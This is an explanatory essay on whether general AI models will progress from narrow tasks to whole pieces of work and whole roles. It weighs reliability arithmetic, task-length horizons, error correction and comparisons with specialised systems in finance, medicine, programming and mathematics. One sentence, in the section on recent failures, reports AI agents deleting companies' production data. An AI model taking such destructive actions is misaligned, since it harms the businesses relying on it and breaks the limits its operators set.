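# Will general AI models improve fast enough to take on whole pieces of work and whole roles?

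## What the gap is and what would count as closing it

General AI models learn from large, varied collections of text, images and code, and people can then use them for almost any task they can describe. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. Since ChatGPT brought such models to the public in late 2022, they have mostly been more useful for parts of a job than for the whole of it. The model suggests a title, summarises some papers or finds a bug, and a person does the rest. How soon models will be able to do the rest matters to anyone planning a budget, a career or a piece of software. People give widely different answers, partly because they mean different things by "soon" and by the gap between doing part of a job and doing all of it.

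Newsrooms encountered the gap early. Axios' *AI is better at handling tough tasks than doing entire jobs* reported that in 2023 editors were finding AI good at headlines and captions, while publishers that had it write entire articles got weak copy and some public embarrassment. The technology site CNET ran 77 AI-written articles on personal finance. After someone pointed out errors in one, the editors audited all of them and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Many fixes were small, such as an incomplete company name, but a few were substantial, and in some articles the editors had to replace phrases that were not original.

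In February 2023, the journalism site Poynter (2023) distinguished formulaic stories, where only the names and numbers change, from more complicated topics, where accuracy broke down. That August, the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, published school sports recaps that Lede AI, a software product, generated from box scores. The recaps failed even though they were about as formulaic as journalism gets. Readers mocked a football recap that named no players and used the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind". Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) noted that a soccer recap had unfilled placeholders where the teams' mascots belonged. The paper's owner, Gannett, paused the experiment.

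Models have changed greatly since then. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Failures continue, too. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk from AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan mentions agents deleting companies' production data. The newsroom stories therefore don't show how well a current model writes, but they still help explain why a whole article differs from a headline. An editor who asks for a headline already has the story, can read five candidates in seconds and throws four away. An article contains dozens of claims, and somebody has to check each one, which CNET's editors were supposed to do when they missed errors.

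### Parts of work and whole roles

Writing a headline is a *narrow application*, meaning a use of AI on one bounded task for which a person has decided the inputs, the output and how to check it. Another example comes from the American broadcaster PBS, which in 2023 was testing whether AI could decode toddlers' unclear speech so that children could talk to characters on screen. Human scriptwriters still wrote every word the characters spoke.

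Work is *end-to-end* when AI takes it from the brief to a usable result without a human doing or repairing any step. A draft that an editor must check line by line and partly rewrite does not meet this standard, however much time it saves.

A *role* is larger still, a job as an employer understands it, with many tasks over months and responsibility for choosing the work and checking it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of her research centre at Georgetown University. No single step is intellectually difficult, but the colleague has to know several awkward web portals, recognise which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to email, whom to phone and who can grant an exception. Hardly any of this knowledge is in a file that someone could paste into a model.

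Narayanan divides a software engineer's role into three layers. Deciding means choosing what to build and for whom. Executing means coding and debugging, which he estimates at perhaps a third of the work. Delivering includes testing, integration, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He says AI is compressing only the executing layer. If he is right, most of the role could remain with a person even if a model wrote all the code.

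According to Axios, Stanford professor Erik Brynjolfsson said in January 2023 that he and his colleagues had broken 950 occupations into tasks and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding is too old to describe current models, but it shows why "AI can do most of the tasks" and "AI can do the job" are separate claims. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, calls the steps AI still does poorly "bottlenecks" in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, because even a small weakness can stop a very capable system from automating a task.

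### What the models are and how they learn

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To work on a project, it needs a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop inside a scaffold, using tools and acting on the results. Claude Code, for instance, is a programming agent that can edit files, run the program, read the error message and try again. The same model can do much better or worse with a different scaffold, which matters when comparing results.

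Developers train the models in stages. A model first learns to predict text by working through an enormous collection of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections after each wrong guess. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Developers then refine it, in part with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People can supply the rewards by rating answers, but that is slow. It is much easier when a program can check the output, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum, and the model can then practise repeatedly without anyone marking its work.

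That is why it helps to separate *checkable tasks*, whose success can be decided quickly and automatically, from *judgement tasks*, whose quality only an informed person can assess, often slowly. Toner credits the rapid progress in mathematics and code to easy checking. She contrasts these with business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong, and with planning a child's summer around camps, dates, reviews and friends. Most people would find an Olympiad problem far harder than the summer plan, but only the Olympiad problem has a clear mark scheme. Much real work mixes the two kinds of task. A few lines of code could have caught the Dispatch's missing mascots, but it would take an informed reader to judge whether the recap was worth reading.

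### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The gap described so far is between AI doing bounded tasks and AI doing whole pieces of work or whole roles. People often confuse it with the competition between general models and *specialised systems*, which are AI systems built or trained for one purpose, such as predicting protein structures.

The newsroom failures belong to the first kind of gap. Both publishers used software built for the job, and it still could not produce reliable articles. MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* quoted CNET's editor describing the company's software as "an internally designed AI engine – not ChatGPT". Lede AI's website advertised "thousands of human-written variations" for its briefs, according to Awful Announcing (2023). A general model writing headlines is also a narrow application, since the term describes the use rather than the underlying technology.

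A legal example shows one gap narrowing while the other stays open. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, announced in August 2024 that its proprietary models beat the leading general ones on its BigLaw Bench test, producing 74% of a finished, expert-quality piece of legal work. In less than a year, Harvey found that seven models outperformed the system it had first tested. These are a vendor's figures on its own test, and Harvey had fitted the newer models into its platform before scoring them, so the platform accounts for some of their performance. Even so, the original system had lost its advantage. These results don't show whether a law firm can hand over a case. At 74%, a lawyer still has to work out which quarter of the work is missing and then complete it.

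The line between general and specialised models is also blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of its kind to many tasks in biology. That is reasonable for a survey of risks, but for a question about jobs it makes more sense to call AlphaFold 3 specialised, since it can't review a contract or run a payroll.

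### Fast enough for what?

Whether progress is fast enough depends on the deadline. For example, an insurer that wants software to read repair invoices and flag overcharging can spend six months building a narrow tool, or wait for a general model that does the job with little preparation. If the general model arrives in month nine, the tool will have been useful for three months. If it arrives in year four, the tool will probably have paid for itself several times over.

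The insurer's wait depends on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. As a rough example, suppose the job requires AI to complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and today's models manage one hour. That length must double three times, which would take eighteen months if it doubles every six months, or nine months if it doubles every three. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that task length is the only obstacle. The finance role at Georgetown would be hard to hand over even if every task in it took ten minutes.

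The mathematics of waiting is older than current AI. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, asked when an astronomer with a long calculation should go to the beach first and buy a faster computer later. Let *N* be the months the job would take on today's machine and *s* the months of waiting. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the job finishes after

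$$s + N \cdot 2^{-s/18}$$

months. Waiting helps only when *N* exceeds 18/ln 2, about 26 months. For a job of 41.2 months the best plan is to do nothing for a year, which brings the finish forward by about three months.

For any other doubling time, the break-even project length is about 1.44 times as long. Delaying the start of a six-month project therefore makes it finish sooner only if the speed of the work doubles in less than about 4.2 months. Even if the speed doubles every three months, the best wait is about six weeks and saves roughly eight days. So the insurer has little reason to wait just because better AI would make the tool quicker to build. A more serious reason to wait is that a better model might make the tool unnecessary.

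Mollick took up that possibility in early 2024, in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. He had helped design a board game that led teams through inventing new products, and was discussing an improved version when GPT-4 proved able to generate product ideas in a couple of minutes. "We could have waited," he writes, but adds that without years of building games he would not have known how to get a model to help. The essay compares the situation to a starship that later, faster ships overtake. One reader made the good objection that a starship cannot change engines in flight, whereas a software team can often swap in the new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

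*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. The best choice depends largely on how much of the next model's improvement an existing tool can absorb. Full deployment earns money at once but captures only a share of later improvement. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns things that raise the value of deploying later, and it can still decide not to deploy. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing from it. The values below come from numbers Tewari chose for illustration, with the capability of today's AI set at 1.

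| Expected future capability | Share of improvement the early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the two rows at 20%, faster progress makes every option more valuable, but it helps the pilot far more than the full deployment, so a firm that expects rapid improvement has more reason to wait before committing. If the system is easy to upgrade, the firm should deploy now instead. The model leaves out competitors in its main version and treats easy upgrading as free, which it is not. Tewari also works for a firm that invests in AI. But the logic fits Harvey's experience rather well, because the original models lost their lead while the platform around them could take in the new ones.

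So expecting rapid progress is not enough reason for the insurer to wait. It might spend a month collecting invoices with known answers and working out which errors are expensive, since that work will be useful whichever model comes next.

### What each side has to show

An average score cannot show that the gap has closed. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any of them. Benchmarks commonly report the same 70% for both agents. A firm can hand over the tasks that the first agent reliably completes, but it has to check everything the second agent does, so it can't hand over any task end to end.

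The optimist has to show that AI is improving fast enough at long tasks that require a lot of judgement to be as reliable as a professional by the deadline in question, without people correcting its work. The sceptic has to show that AI is improving so slowly at some necessary part of that work that the part will still need a person at the deadline. Neither high exam scores nor a list of silly mistakes is enough to establish either claim.

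Occasionally the two sides have agreed on evidence in advance. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether skills that models learn in games, code and simulations will carry over to messier real-world work. Narayanan, the more sceptical, accepts that substantial carry-over would count against his view. Cotra asks about an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. He replies that this would be "super convincing", because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would produce such reliability.

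## Arguments that general models will, or will not, catch up

Perhaps the best-known argument for betting on general models is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a field into a system, which helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and methods that can use any amount of it overtake the hand-crafted ones. The two methods he has in mind are search, which means trying huge numbers of possibilities, and learning. He concludes that general methods win in the end "by a large margin".

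The history supports his argument. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players understand. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

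But Sutton's conclusion is about methods, not models. The 1997 chess program used special hardware and could do nothing except play chess. Someone could accept the whole essay and still expect a system trained only on proteins to beat Claude at predicting protein structures. The essay does count against tools full of hand-written rules, such as an invoice checker into which an insurer's staff have typed what they know about car repairs. Its argument is harder to apply to whole jobs, because search and learning both need some signal of success, and that signal is much less clear for running a budget or writing a feature article than for winning a chess game.

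### Does practice on checkable work carry over?

Optimists must therefore also assume that skills carry over from one kind of task to another. A model trained to repair software has to plan, detect results that look wrong and try another approach, and any long job requires the same skills. If these skills are general, training on tasks with checkable results should also make a model better at tasks that require judgement.

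There is some evidence for this, mostly from software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 with those by a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often, while the older one tended to repeat the failed action. Both still seemed to struggle in messier settings, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to look for information. In July 2026 Narayanan still described AI as much better at checkable tasks than at others. That could mean that little skill carries over from checkable tasks to others, or that a lot does but direct practice works faster. To find out which, someone would have to train a model further on code alone and test it before and after on work that needs judgement.

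Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, argues in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that models gain abilities piecemeal and through a great deal of labour. Early models got their breadth from the public web, and the labs have now used nearly all of that. To improve a model in a particular area of finance or healthcare, researchers collect or generate data for that area, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. A person needs far less practice and can apply it more widely.

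Piecemeal progress can be rapid, and Ng expects it to remain so. A lab has to build its browser simulations only once to give every customer a model that can use a browser. The work also takes less human labour if AI can do some of it. In another letter, *Don't Believe The Hype!*, Ng says that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "decades away or longer", but that timeline doesn't follow from piecemeal progress alone. The number of domains would also have to be enormous, or the labour would have to stay expensive.

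His example of a résumé screener is more persuasive. One of his teams built a decent one after a lot of customisation. No lab can do all of it in advance, because what a particular employer wants in a candidate isn't on the web. The same goes for the Georgetown finance job.

The software engineer Steve Newman raises a different worry in *AI is Racing Forward*, which he wrote when OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 only as a preview. He argues that people test AI mainly on self-contained, checkable tasks and don't bother to test it on work like troubleshooting an unhappy team, so the difficulties of such work stay hidden until models are good enough to attempt it. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and looks ready to win everything until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or had a teammate.

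One of Newman's readers objected that several of his examples are about access to information. The reader suggested that a model given the team's emails and chat history might troubleshoot the team quite well. That seems fair, but the objection doesn't apply to another of Newman's examples, a tightly plotted novel, for which the model already has all the information it needs.

Newman's best evidence is o1. Long chains of reasoning did not appear just because models got bigger, and OpenAI had to introduce a new way of training. But researchers also found that missing ability and supplied it within two years of GPT-4. Newman gives a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know all the steps that remain, but he cannot say how many more abilities are missing or how long each will take.

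### Small errors in long tasks

Another argument against catching up is that a model can get almost every step of a long job right and still be unlikely to finish the whole job without a mistake. If a job has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, then the chance of finishing without an error is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the chances are 90% and 37%.

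Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic into a reason for optimism. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step job. This improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, where it looks like stagnation, but it makes the job the model can finish ten times as long.

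The researchers also tested whether accuracy stays constant as a job goes on. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and told them which word to look up next and add to a running total, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in this test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering mostly did not. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four steps at once. R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. These figures are for 2025 models doing sums and are out of date, but the differences are far too large for slightly better arithmetic to explain.

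The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

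$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for a success rate *p* is *T*<sub>50</sub> × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

The horizon must double about six times for the success rate on tasks of the same length to rise from 50% to 99%. Ord estimated that this would take about four years, using the seven-month doubling time METR had then measured. With a four-month doubling time, it would take about two years. If Ord's model is right, unreliability delays the handover of long tasks but doesn't prevent it.

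In practice, METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, where a constant failure rate predicts about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had let the rate change during a task by replacing *t*/*T*<sub>50</sub> in the formula with (*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>. A value of 1 for *k* means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a rate that falls as the task goes on. AI agents came out at about 0.6 and humans at about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the two versions give these task lengths:

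| Success rate required | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, models do better on tasks longer than eight hours but worse on shorter ones, because more of the failures come early. The figures in the bottom row are not very reliable in either column. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

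The failure rate may not even fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same curve can arise when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. The long tasks that agents complete are then mostly the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to drop. The same curve can also arise when the failure rate rises during each task.

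Zhao also gave a small open model a 24-step calculation, both alone and as the first half of a 48-step calculation. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were alone, but in only 573 of 800 when they were part of the longer calculation. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This is a toy problem, but it is evidence against assuming that each part of a long job is as easy as it would be alone.

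### Repairing mistakes

All the arithmetic so far assumes that errors are never fixed, but people fix most of their mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then end in a lasting error, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Its chance of completing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%.

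*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of error correction. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right should fail after about 100 moves.

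The researchers made each move a separate question, showed the model only what it needed for that move, and threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. They then kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

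With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, or roughly a one-in-three chance of a perfect game. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The real system played the whole game without an error, and fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result for MD5, a method of computing a file's digital fingerprint. A model worked through a long chain of tool calls, each depending on the last, and repeatedly sampling individual operations made it reliable.

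So compounding errors do not rule out long jobs, but the puzzle suited this method very well. The researchers had defined the steps in advance, and each step had only one correct move, so votes for it added up. An editor who asks a model ten times for the opening of a feature gets ten different openings, so the votes would not add up. If the model has misunderstood the brief, the votes will all reflect the same misunderstanding.

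For ordinary work, a lot depends on whether agents can tell when they have gone wrong. Narayanan's team counts this as one part of reliability, along with giving consistent results, coping with small changes and failing in ways that people can undo. In the talk from AI as Normal Technology, he reports that accuracy rose sharply across roughly two years of models from three companies, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, automated or trusted with high stakes, but not all three at once. This is the sceptics' best evidence on reliability, but it covers the recent past, and Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving.

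### Splitting a long project into short tasks

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that if models get good at tasks lasting a week or two, they may not need to get good at anything longer. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people would be hopeless, she points out, because each action depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple browser game is a little easier to divide. A month-long project often benefits from division, and teams nearly always break up a year's work. She suspects that most software projects that take many months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving, with some agents planning and handing out the work and others doing it.

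Consistency matters a great deal for taking on whole roles. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 25 tasks of 80 hours. At a 50% success rate per task, the chance of getting all 25 right first time is about one in 34 million. At 99%, it is 78%. But if there is a reliable way to check whether each task is finished, agents can retry the ones they fail. Even at a 50% success rate, they would then need about 50 attempts in total. That could be affordable for software with good tests. For a marketing campaign, it isn't clear what would serve as the tests, and Cotra limits her argument to software.

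She also thinks it "*probably* won't fully work". People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that the task list doesn't capture. Dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might take two months. But agents are cheap and tireless enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams bother with. Her argument seems strong for large, well-specified software and much weaker for a role like the one at Georgetown, where the hard part is knowing who to call.

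In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, takes the idea of dividing work further and concludes that nobody needs a general worker. He argues that AI systems are useful because they perform tasks, and that developers get broad abilities by combining narrower ones. For example, a self-driving car that holds conversations has separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Drexler thinks putting every ability into one independent agent would add complexity and risk for little benefit, so he expects a growing collection of bounded services.

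Drexler expects that AI services, including services that develop new ones, could together automate human tasks thoroughly, so a role could disappear even if no single AI system takes it over. He wrote just before it became clear how much a single large language model could do. The same model now often translates, summarizes and writes code, which weakens the case for building a separate system for each task. His idea that AI systems would do bounded jobs has held up better, since companies commonly use instructions and a scaffold to give a general model a bounded job.

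### The part of the job that remains

Suppose AI does a share *s* of a role instantly and perfectly, and a person still does the rest. Output per worker can then rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If AI takes over 32 hours of a 40-hour week, the automated share, *s*, is 80%. The worker can then do the remaining eight hours' work five times in a week, so output rises fivefold. At 99%, output rises a hundredfold. In both cases, the employer still needs the worker. Narayanan estimates that coding is about a third of a software engineer's work, so output would rise by a factor of only 1.5 even if coding took no time.

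Real gains will usually be smaller, because somebody has to check the AI's work. If every hour of work it takes over needs 15 minutes of checking, the fivefold gain from automating 80% of the work falls to two and a half. The amount of work left to people can also change. Narayanan thinks the work of deciding what to build and delivering it is growing as coding gets cheaper. If the work left to the engineer grew by a quarter, the engineer's 1.5-fold gain would fall to 1.2. Employers can reduce the work left to people by redesigning the job, for example by replacing a portal that only one person understands.

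The formula is good at explaining why a role can survive very capable AI, but much less useful for predicting how many people will hold that role. If one person can do the work of five and customers don't want more output, the other four may lose their jobs even though AI can't do any of those jobs completely.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor describe four stages: models gain a capability, companies turn it into products, early users work out how to use them, and organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. They think the last stage is the slowest and expect it to take decades. When electricity reached factories, owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever the work needed it and arrange the building around an assembly line.

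This argument is more about employers than models, so even if it is right, general models could become able to do a whole role years before most firms let them. The comparison with electric motors also has a weak point. A motor couldn't help redesign the factory, but a capable agent could do some of the redesign, connect the old software to the new and learn to use awkward portals as they are. An agent still couldn't change the law on who may approve a patient's treatment, and Narayanan counts regulation among the barriers that no new model will remove.

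## General models against systems built for one purpose

A company that doubts a general model will be good enough at its work can build or buy a specialised system instead. An early example is BloombergGPT, a language model announced in March 2023 by Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news. Bloomberg trained the model, which has 50 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model), on a mixture of financial documents and general text. It beat existing models on financial tasks. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the announcement, and a few months later Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, using BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper. They also included the best small models that researchers had trained for each single task. All scores are out of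 100, though the measure differs between tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Answering linked questions about company accounts | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |
| Picking out names in financial contracts | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |

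GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, with the widest margin on the one that needed arithmetic and reasoning. It still fell well short of the 89.4 that human experts scored on the questions about accounts. BloombergGPT's better score on names is weak evidence for financial training, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model, scored 61.0. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better mainly because it was larger. If so, the results show that a firm of Bloomberg's size could not keep up by adding financial text, but not that such text is useless for training.

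The small models outperformed BloombergGPT on all four tasks and GPT-4 on two, but their performance depended heavily on their training data. The one that scored 82.7 on names was trained on similar contracts, and the same method scored only 17.2 after training on general text.

### Medicine and programming

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training a general model further on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. Across nine sets of medical questions, GPT-4 with this simple prompting scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven, the same on one, and a tenth of a point higher on one.

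In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed how they prompted GPT-4 without changing the model itself. Their method, Medprompt, first has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for a set of practice questions and discards any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For each exam question, it then finds the five most similar practice questions and includes them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. This raised the MedQA score to 90.2% and put GPT-4 ahead of Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine question sets and level with it on the ninth.

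Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but they set aside a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those. The method isn't specific to medicine, and it raised scores by about as much on exams in law, accounting and nursing. But it needs plenty of questions with known answers, which a hospital lacks for many of its real decisions, and Nori and colleagues warn against taking exam scores as evidence of value in medical practice.

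Specialised models had a more lasting advantage with medical images. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and specialist models that take both images and text. Without further training, the specialist models often did better. After modest further training on the task, the general models often matched or beat them.

OpenAI similarly compared two of its own systems. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils, it trained its reasoning model o1 further on code and put it inside a procedure that people had designed. The combined system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on invented inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle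 of the field. Submitting 50 of these programs at random would have scored 156.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 scored 396 with the same limit of 50 submissions, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the outputs, a strategy it had developed on its own in training.

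The test took place after the competition, and OpenAI still selected 50 of about 1,000 attempts, simply by taking those that had used the most computation. Specialising o1 was also useful for a time, since the extra training and the procedure raised its rating on the competition site Codeforces from 1673 to 2214. The specialised version was the better system for a matter of months, until the next general model, o3, reached 2724.

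### Mathematics

In July 2024 the best AI systems for competition mathematics were still specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, while AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

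The systems that solved five of six Olympiad problems in 2025 were general language models trained to reason. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants. Google gave its Gemini model a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, so it had a little more help than a customer's version would.

General models have since moved on to research. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The question is how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that a carefully scaled square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least

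$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, which is enough to beat the grid by an ever-growing factor as *n* increases. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

It is a little less clear whether the next big result came from a general model. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. It proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) does not call the model general-purpose, but it describes one that was still in training, had set records on benchmarks "including mathematics", and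 worked through agents that could run code and read saved web pages. That sounds like a general model in a very large scaffold. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. People also steered the system by assigning versions of the problem to different groups, moving agents to the most promising problem and passing useful ideas between groups.

October's results needed a much simpler setup. OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, almost all of it from one agent answering one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computation per result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points govern how regularly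 the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, all the points in doubt have a real part of 1/2, and the October proof showed that none has a real part above 7/8.

Within weeks, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude, a general model, with a crucial suggestion near the end.

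General models may have overtaken systems built for one purpose partly because they draw on more fields. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used deep results about number systems that few people had thought relevant to points on a plane, a connection that a system that knows only geometry could not have made. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), one of the mathematicians who studied the October proof on prime numbers called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

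The success rate matters as much as the proofs for judging whether AI can take on whole jobs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. It estimates, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 of computation. If failures cost about as much as successes, the total was perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for solving an open problem in mathematics. A 9% success rate would be useless in an accountant preparing tax returns, but mathematicians can accept it because Lean can identify a correct proof, once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

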